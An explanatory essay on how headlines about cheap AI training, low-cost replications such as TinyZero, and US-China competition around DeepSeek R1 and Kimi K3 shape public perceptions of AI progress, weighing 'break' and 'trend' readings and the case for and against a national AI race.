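# How public stories about AI costs, replications and national competition shape perceived progress

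## The three kinds of story and the events behind them

The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* appeared in early February 2025, about a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American technology investors with an AI model called R1. The story was about a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that had taught a small existing model to solve one kind of number puzzle. Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the work, had noted that testing the method on general reasoning would cost much more. But a reader could take the headline to mean that anyone with $30 could now build a model as good as one of the world's best.

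People outside the field learn much of what they believe about AI progress from three kinds of story. In the first, a company trains a strong model very cheaply. In the second, a small team copies a known ability for a few dollars. In the third, one country, usually China, catches up with another, usually the United States. These stories are normally based on a real event, but "progress" can mean several things, and headlines seldom make clear which of them has happened.

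### Three meanings of progress

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given date (the public frontier counts only released models). Progress can mean that the frontier has moved, so that some model can now do what no model could do before. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more computing power in training, and only modestly to better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and on letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

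Progress can also mean that a known capability has become cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of better training methods and chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer who spends as much as before can train a better model. Because the same improvements produce both effects, a cheap model is weak evidence that the richest developers have lost their lead. They can usually apply the same savings to a much larger budget.

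"Cheaper" can also refer to two different costs. Training a model costs money once, while running it costs money every time someone asks it a question, and the two costs can change separately. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running models and finds that scores on standard tests rise more slowly once total spending per test is capped. The effect is strong for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and considerably weaker for tests of programming and competition mathematics. Some of the apparent progress at the frontier therefore comes from paying for more computation per question.

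The remaining sense is spread, meaning that more developers can do what only one or two could do before. *Increased Compute Efficiency* illustrates this with three imaginary developers with different resources. The richest reaches a given capability first, and by the time the poorest reaches it, the other two are well past it. Spread may be slower than people tend to assume, since *Secret Sauce* finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains stays inside the companies that made them.

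Stories about a cheap training run are about a known capability getting cheaper. A $30 copy is an example of spread, though often the method has spread with much less of the capability that made it famous. National stories are harder to classify. When a Chinese company matches a model that an American company released some months earlier, a capability has spread across a border, but the frontier moves only if the newer model does something no earlier model could. For a similar reason, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends that analysts separately measure the resources used to build a model, the efficiency of reaching a fixed level of capability, the price, and the model's behaviour, rather than look for one test to represent them all.

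### How a model is made

R1 makes a convenient example, since DeepSeek published a fairly detailed account of how it built the model.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, cut into short fragments called tokens, and a computer adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably follow instructions. R1 is built on a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

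Pre-training uses most of the computing, which is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on that cluster, so the full 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million GPU-hours and a little under two months. Extending the length of text that the model can handle at once took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and turning the base model into a usable assistant, called DeepSeek-V3, took 5,000. DeepSeek converted the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours into the much-repeated $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The total covers the final training run, which is the one successful computation that produces a model, and excludes the experiments and failed attempts before it.

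Everything done to a base model afterwards is called post-training. For R1 the central technique was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that used this technique in its simplest form. DeepSeek gave V3-Base problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program marked them. Each answer's score was the difference between its reward and the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards (a measure of their spread around the average).

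Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring a separate reward for layout. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training adjusts the parameters to make answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. After 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

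The procedure therefore needs a base model that is already right some of the time. According to DeepSeek, V3-Base had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could produce plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and tended to mix English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and about 800,000 worked examples, along with more reinforcement learning.

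According to the revised version of the R1 paper, all this training, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours. When the hours used to train V3-Base are included, the base model accounts for roughly 95% of the computing in R1's final training runs. Anyone who starts from a base model that someone else has trained, as the Berkeley group did, avoids most of that computing.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek released R1 this way, under a licence that permits commercial use. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but do not publish the weights. An open-weight release spreads a capability almost immediately to those with the hardware to run the model, even if they do not know how to train one.

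Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to distil six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, starting from models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It had also used an earlier model in the R1 series to teach the assistant version of V3 part of its reasoning. Distillation lets a developer acquire an ability without repeating the work that first produced it, so the cost of a distilled model is a poor measure of what the ability originally cost to develop.

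### The releases and their headlines

In December 2024, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up founded by the head of a Chinese quantitative trading fund, released DeepSeek-V3 with open weights and said it performed comparably to leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Public accounts focused on the cost. *DeepSeek's Lesson*, a commentary dated 5 February 2025 from the American policy research institute RAND, called V3 "a GPT-4-level model for just $5.6 million".

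DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with a release note that put it "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's reasoning model (DeepSeek, 2025). The technology site VentureBeat ran a headline about matching o1 "at 95% less cost". This referred to the price of using the model, since DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output and OpenAI charged $60. A week later, on the day of a steep fall in American technology shares, McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reported that DeepSeek said it had made R1 for under $6 million. That figure was the cost of training a different DeepSeek model, V3. The price of using R1 and the cost of training V3 were now both circulating as facts about R1. The investor Gavin Baker, whom McKenna quoted, distinguished between them and thought the low price of use mattered more than the training figure.

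**Small replications, January and February 2025.** *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley project, came out the same week as R1 and started from existing Qwen2.5 models. Pan announced that the group had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". Tom's Hardware, in *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, more or less limited its claim to the method and gave the model's size as 3 billion parameters, less than half a percent of R1's. The Independent did mention the game in its headline, but wrote that DeepSeek's AI had been replicated "using" Countdown, where Pan had written "in". That wording presented the game as the means of replication rather than a limit on the result.

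On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released preview versions of two open-weight V4 models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Its announcement described the larger one as "rivaling the world's top closed-source models". Bloomberg linked the release to the previous year's in its headline, *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, combined price and the national theme in one headline by also mentioning "full support" from chips made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave a more exact description in *DeepSeek V4*, calling it "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price", which separates the model's capability from its price and does not imply that the frontier had moved.

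On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that day that K3 was "further shrinking the performance gap" between Chinese and American models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* went further, describing China as "rapidly erasing America's lead". In the Associated Press's *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, O'Brien (2026) then compared the excitement to the panic over DeepSeek and quoted an analyst, Patrick Moorhead, who called it an overreaction of the same kind. By 21 July the comparison had appeared in the headline of Liu (2026), *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*.

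Moonshot had been more modest. Its launch post on the Kimi site put K3's overall performance behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest proprietary models of the time. In Moonshot's own results table, K3 beats both on SWE Marathon, a programming test, and trails Fable 5 by almost ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. K3 also didn't fit the story of the cheap Chinese model very well. The post gives no training cost, and Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, nearly seven times what DeepSeek had charged for R1. Axios opened with "a fraction of the cost" and only later noted that the price was close to that of Anthropic's mid-range models.

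How much we can conclude from any of these headlines depends on four questions. What does a published training cost include and leave out? When a small team reproduces a famous method for a few dollars, how much of the original's capability has it reproduced? How can anyone measure, in months, how far one country's models are behind another's? How have the stories themselves affected markets, policy and public opinion?

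## Two readings of the cheap Chinese models: a break with the past, or a point on a trend

Since January 2025, people have drawn two different conclusions from the same releases. In the break reading, DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese firm that could not freely buy the best chips, came close to the best American models, so money and chips protect a lead less well than most people had thought. In the trend reading, the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability had been falling steeply for years, and DeepSeek reached a level others had already reached, at roughly the cost one should have expected by then.

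### The case for a break

The columnist Fareed Zakaria wrote in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that Americans had counted on funding, good chips and innovation to keep them well ahead, and that this "now looks like hubris". He allowed that nobody outside DeepSeek knew exactly what the model had cost, or how much the company had relied on American models to train it. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Yasir Atalan described the old assumption that American firms could afford enormous computing budgets and that export controls would keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. DeepSeek's R1 put that assumption in doubt, and Atalan counted three other Chinese labs that claimed to match OpenAI's o1 at about the same time.

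The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* went further. Observers had put OpenAI and its American peers two or three years ahead of their Chinese rivals, but DeepSeek had caught up "in a matter of months" on weakened chips. The article concluded that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware, that no lab can hold a lasting technical lead, and that small firms and middle powers would soon join in, using the methods DeepSeek had published. Investors in frontier models may also never get their money back if a rival can offer something similar a few months later for much less. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind American AI policy, lists among them the idea that the United States can protect these multi-billion-dollar investments from rivals who free-ride on them.

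Kimi K3 is better evidence than R1 was that the cheap Chinese models are a break with the past. A week before its release, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, then released K3, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked third in the world. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, agreed that a very talented small team had made up for much of the shortage of computing power.

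Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI". Most analysts had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind, but he thought the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that K3 didn't have to be the best model in the world to threaten the prices American labs charge, and with them the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and customers would be able to run it on their own machines. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) said Chinese models offer something like 90% of an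 American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost.

One reply is that the Chinese labs copied American models. Chris McGuire, speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, said that distillation lets a company get a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at effectively no cost. Chan accepted that distillation had played a part, but thought the gap between K3 and the top American models was too narrow for it to be the whole explanation. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had no commercial reason to flatter Moonshot, said much the same. The reply also answers only half of the argument. If K3 owes a lot to Claude, reaching the frontier still takes money, because somebody had to pay for Claude. But if rivals can copy Anthropic's lead by asking its model questions, that is still bad news for Anthropic's investors.

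### Amodei's case for a trend

Dario Amodei made the fullest case for the trend reading in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. He published the essay in late January 2025, after Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, and began it with three patterns in how AI develops.

The first is scaling, which means that a developer who spends more on training gets a better model, fairly predictably. In Amodei's made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%.

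He called the second "shifting the curve". Developers keep finding better designs and better ways to use their chips, and the chips themselves improve. Doubling efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million and the cost of the 60% model from $100 million to $50 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by 1.68x a year. In 2025 he guessed that all the improvements together cut them by about 4x a year.

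The third, "shifting the paradigm", happens when developers find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pre-training on text. In 2024 they began to put serious effort into reinforcement learning for reasoning, the technique behind o1 and R1.

With these in place, Amodei worked out what DeepSeek-V3 should have cost. His yardstick was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that had cost "a few $10M's" to train. The calculation has two steps:

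1. At 4x a year, a model as good as Sonnet should cost about a quarter as much to train a year later.
2. V3 was not as good as Sonnet. Amodei put the difference at about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that with the same methods a developer could have reached V3's level for half of Sonnet's cost. He thought this generous to DeepSeek.

Multiplying the two gives 4 × 2 = 8, so it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year before. He judged DeepSeek to be on the trend at best. He added that people who compared $6 million with the billions that American companies spend were comparing one training run with a company's whole budget.

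Amodei did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected saving, and he later called this a milestone in an interview with ChinaTalk. He also considered V3, which had drawn little public attention in December, the real innovation, and R1 much less interesting.

Amodei attributed R1 to what he called a "crossover point". Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new, he argued, that every company was still spending little on it, and raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. A company that already had a strong base model could therefore match the leader for very little money. He guessed that making R1 from V3 had cost very little, and DeepSeek's later figures are consistent with this. At the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, the extra training comes to about $294,000. Amodei expected it to become expensive to keep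 up soon, as companies moved to spending hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on this stage.

Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't lead companies to spend less, because a developer can use the savings to train a better model, which is the performance effect again. In his example, a company that keeps spending $100 million after efficiency doubles gets what $200 million would have bought before, which on the same curve is a model that solves about 66% of the tasks instead of 60%. He held that the more capable model is worth so much that companies always choose it, and raise their budgets as well. He thought people who expected spending to fall pictured AI as a product of constant quality, like a television, which gets cheaper until everybody has one.

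In *DeepSeek Debates*, the SemiAnalysis report on the episode, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) added that the public had ignored similar falls in cost before. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3 had fallen 1,200-fold since GPT-3 came out in 2020. A month before R1, Google had released Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a reasoning model that was considerably cheaper than R1 and beat it on the results Google reported, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Google had published only three benchmarks, which limits the comparison. Patel and colleagues thought the world paid attention this time because the lab was in China. They still credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach that combination of cost and capability.

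Some commentators also read K3 as a point on a trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, fell exactly on the line through earlier Chinese models. He quoted Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, as saying that K3 was roughly where he would have expected it on the curve. K3 also followed months of underlying work that Moonshot's chief executive had described in a public talk in March, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

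### How well each reading holds up

Amodei's result depends on the rate of 4x a year, which he offered as a guess, and on Sonnet's cost, which he declined to give exactly. Outsiders can't check either number. The table shows what a model 2x worse than Sonnet should have cost a year later under different values of both. DeepSeek's published figure was $5.6 million.

| Fall in cost per year | Expected saving | If Sonnet cost $20M | If Sonnet cost $30M | If Sonnet cost $50M |
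|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x (the 2020 estimate, algorithms only) | 3.4x | $6.0M | $8.9M | $14.9M |
| 4x (Amodei's guess) | 8x | $2.5M | $3.8M | $6.3M |
| 10x | 20x | $1.0M | $1.5M | $2.5M |

The table includes a 10x row because Patel and colleagues attributed a figure of that size to Amodei, though his essay doesn't use it as a yearly rate. At 4x, DeepSeek did worse than the trend unless Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. At 1.68x, DeepSeek beat the trend in every column, but that rate excludes gains from better chips and is probably too low.

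Amodei's calculation also uses a full year, although he described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, costs would fall by only 2.2x to 3.2x over that period, so the expected saving is 4.5x to 6.3x rather than 8x. V3 was then on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, which fits "a few $10M's" well. His main conclusion still holds, but "probably not even that" seems a bit harsh on DeepSeek.

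Amodei also had reasons to want this answer. His company raises money on the expectation that heavy spending will keep it ahead, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, which he called even more important after DeepSeek. These are reasons to discount his guesses somewhat. But he also took DeepSeek's cost figure at face value, set aside the reports of distillation and praised the engineering, none of which helped his case. SemiAnalysis, which sells research to people on all sides of the chip trade, also used a rate of about 4x.

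The break reading has a different weakness. Showing that a model broke the trend requires saying what the trend predicted, and the 2025 articles mostly don't. The Diplomat article put R1's price at 2% of o1's without considering how fast such prices normally fall. Chan's claim of 90% for a fraction of the cost is also less surprising than it sounds. On Amodei's example curve, a model with 90% of the $100 million model's score costs about $50 million to train even without any new inventions, because the last few points are expensive. After a year of falling costs, it would be nearer $13 million.

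Evidence might settle whether the break reading is right. If costs fall 4x a year, a firm with half the leader's training budget should trail by about six months, and a firm with a quarter of it by a year. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3 about five months behind on the Epoch index. K3 would therefore beat the trend only if Moonshot had trained it for clearly less than half of what the leaders spent, which nobody outside the company can check. Moonshot claimed in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3's design and training methods were about 2.5 times as efficient as those of K2, its model from the previous summer. That gain is no more than one would expect at Amodei's rate.

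K3 is also an odd example of making do with little computing power. It was the largest open-weight model anyone had released, and Mowshowitz thought its size explained many of its gains. Patel pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. The Decoder reported that, according to Artificial Analysis, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, because it uses a lot of tokens to reach an answer. It was much cheaper than Fable 5, which cost $2.75.

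But Amodei's trend line describes what a fixed level of ability costs over time, while Mowshowitz's describes how good the best Chinese models are at each date, whatever they cost. Mowshowitz's line runs through the models that Chinese labs have released since DeepSeek, so if R1 marked the start of faster progress in China, later models would sit on the faster line and look unremarkable. K3's place on that line shows that Moonshot did not leap ahead of other Chinese labs, but we can't use it to judge whether the line is steeper than Americans had assumed in 2024.

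The two readings are closer than their proponents suggest. If costs fall 4x a year, a model that took $100 million to train can be matched for $25 million a year later and for about $6 million the year after that. By Amodei's own figures, then, money buys only a temporary lead, which is most of what Zakaria and Atalan were saying. He would answer that well-informed people already knew this. His real disagreement with Axios and Chan is over how much a lead of some months is worth. Amodei thinks it may be worth almost anything, because sufficiently capable AI could help to build its successors and make the lead last. The commercial version of the break reading starts from the point, made in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that most corporate work does not need the smartest model available.

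### What became of the predictions of early 2025

Amodei predicted that American companies would keep spending more, and that the most advanced systems would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips by 2026 or 2027. Atalan thought R1 had undermined the old assumption about computing budgets, but he also expected demand for chips to grow, because cheaper training would bring more projects into the market. They were right about the direction. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's share prospectus of October 2026, which shows $5.6 billion spent on computing in the second quarter of that year and commitments to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion more on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The SpaceX deals and data-center leases, which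 Forlini lists separately, would account for most of the difference.

OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Costs this high rule out the idea, which briefly frightened investors in January 2025, that efficient models would leave the industry with more chips than it needed. They don't prove that companies put every saving into smarter models, because they cover much more than training, including the computing that customers use.

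The worry that cheap rivals would stop American labs from earning their money back has not come true so far, at least for Anthropic. The company took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, when K3 came out, its revenue still grew by 45%, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considered that a poor quarter by Anthropic's standards, and thought the reason was that its models had temporarily slipped in quality relative to those of OpenAI and others. Two quarters is a short time in which to judge commitments that run for up to twenty years.

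Amodei expected American companies to match DeepSeek's efficiency soon, by following the usual cost trend rather than by copying. At least one, OpenAI, seems to have kept up by July 2026, since its GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than K3 and cost only about a tenth more per task. Patel and colleagues had said that nobody should be shocked if costs fell another 5x by the end of 2025. They meant the cost of a fixed level of ability, which the list prices of new flagship models don't measure. Those prices went up, with K3 costing far more than R1 and Fable 5 costing $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026). Customers who always wanted the best model were paying more in 2026 than the news coverage of January 2025 would have led them to expect.

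The trend camp's worst predictions were about how many firms would be near the frontier. Amodei had written that several companies' ability to produce good reasoning models would "rapidly cease" as spending rose, and Patel and colleagues expected followers to take longer to catch up. But in November 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, reported that a growing number of Chinese firms were building models at the Chinese frontier and at the frontier of open-weight models, though still behind the leading American ones. By the summer of 2026 Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba had strong models, as did DeepSeek. Meituan, a consumer internet company, had one that matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from that February, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz, who holds the trend reading, put K3 ahead of models from Google, Meta and SpaceX on the Epoch index.

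Followers did not fall further behind, either. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind the leaders in 2026, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. That estimate comes from tests of hacking skills. Mowshowitz responds that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to, which is reasonable but isn't what Amodei or SemiAnalysis had forecast. A better defence is scaling01's suggestion that American labs were holding back larger models because of legal uncertainty. If so, their lead was larger than the publicly available models showed.

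The Diplomat's writer correctly expected more competitors but was wrong about who they would be. No middle power has produced a model in this group. The newcomers are Chinese, and several are large or well-funded companies. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only companies at the very top.

Chips still matter for serving models to users, a need that neither side stressed in early 2025. DIGITIMES reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of K3's launch because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind had said that week that a small lab with good judgment can reduce the computing needed to make a frontier model, "even if it can't afford to serve one".

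## Is there a national race in AI? The case for and the case against

Most people who argued over DeepSeek and Kimi K3 assumed that the United States and China are in a race. In this race narrative, AI development is a contest between nations that one of them will win. Many Americans fear that Beijing is trying to build superintelligent AI before anyone else. Several China specialists doubt the race narrative. They accept that the two countries compete, but don't think Beijing has that goal.

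### From the 2017 plan to "Winning the Race"

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer investigation, dates American fears of falling behind to 2017. A sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS soon likened the contest to the space race. By 2018 such talk was common enough that *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race.

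Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

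ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, and officials became much more interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. According to Transformer, the ideas spread through Washington that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whichever country had it first would dominate for good.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these ideas in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centers and power plants. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centers and energy, and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Later in 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the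 Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on the cover, yet some of the administration's leading AI officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology.

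The two finish lines call for opposite policies on chips, because a country that wants to reach AGI first should keep its best chips away from its rival, while one that wants everyone to use its technology should sell them. In 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which angered many of Washington's security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200. American officials have therefore used the same race to justify both restricting chip exports and relaxing the restrictions.

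### The case that the rivalry is real

The most ambitious argument says that the first country to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over all others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine and reconstruct it from the writings of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others. It has three steps:

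1. AI becomes able to do AI research, so progress speeds up and the leader pulls away.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as very advanced cyberattacks, swarms of drones, or missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear strike.
3. The leader can then stop every other country's AI programme, by threats or by force, at little cost to itself.

The first step is why Amodei puts such a high value on a lead of some months. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead amounts to what would once have been five years of progress. The paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

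If one country may end up with that much power, how it is governed matters a great deal. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies build AI quickly together, deny their rivals the best chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming more democratic. This argument assumes only that China could gain that power first if the United States slowed down, not that China is racing today.

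The founders of several Chinese AI companies have said AGI is their aim. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a Believer and a Skeptic, collects their statements. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's ultimate goal. The Believer can also point to statements from closer to the state. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of "artificial general intelligence". In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, called the technology a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers.

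Chris McGuire made a different case to the Council on Foreign Relations in the summer of 2026. He argued that as long as China is close behind, American politicians will find it very hard to pass any rule that might endanger the country's lead, and Chinese developers will cut corners on safety because they believe they can catch up. He wants the United States to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power, so that a longer lead gives it time to write sensible rules. His argument for widening the gap doesn't depend on anyone ever gaining a decisive advantage.

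A cruder version is common in the AI industry. As Thompson (2026) describes it in *How China Thinks About AI*, America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The conclusion depends on the claim that China won't slow down, and Thompson complains that the people who made this argument to him often began by saying they were no experts on China.

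The dominance doctrine in particular faces good objections. A January 2026 commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and predicts that Chinese labs will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not attack before the United States had won. They also note that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

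I find the first step of the doctrine more plausible than the others. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering work in AI development, so the idea that AI could speed up AI research considerably is no longer far-fetched. But a safe victory over a nuclear power would also require several further steps to succeed, and nobody has experience with any of them.

### The case that the race is mostly an American story

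Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, suggests asking whose agendas the idea of rivalry serves.

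People who doubt there is a race rely mainly on what the Chinese government has written. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, its most detailed AI strategy, is about getting industries to use AI and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the goal as putting AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. He also counted 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous plan. The count shows that AI matters a lot to Beijing, but not what Beijing wants it for. On AGI, the plan says only that China will "explore development paths".

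Even that phrase may mean less than it seems to, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many different tasks. A few months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, the party newspaper People's Daily explained it in roughly that way. The industry ministry then made it a funding theme, listed with humanoid robots and the metaverse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

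A government that wanted to reach AGI first would also have to gather a great deal of computing power in one place, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do so. The sums involved are also much smaller than in the United States. The table combines figures from Transformer and ChinaTalk, most of them from early 2025.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies' capital spending | Alibaba: $52.4 billion over three years for cloud and AI, or $17.5 billion a year | In 2024 alone, Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
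| Largest announced programme | Bank of China: $28 billion a year for five years, spread over many industries | Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture: an intended $100 billion a year |
| Money behind a leading start-up | Zhipu: about $2 billion from all investors | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |
| Size of computing clusters | 1,024 chips in projects under the industry ministry's AGI scheme | About 100,000 chips in the largest |

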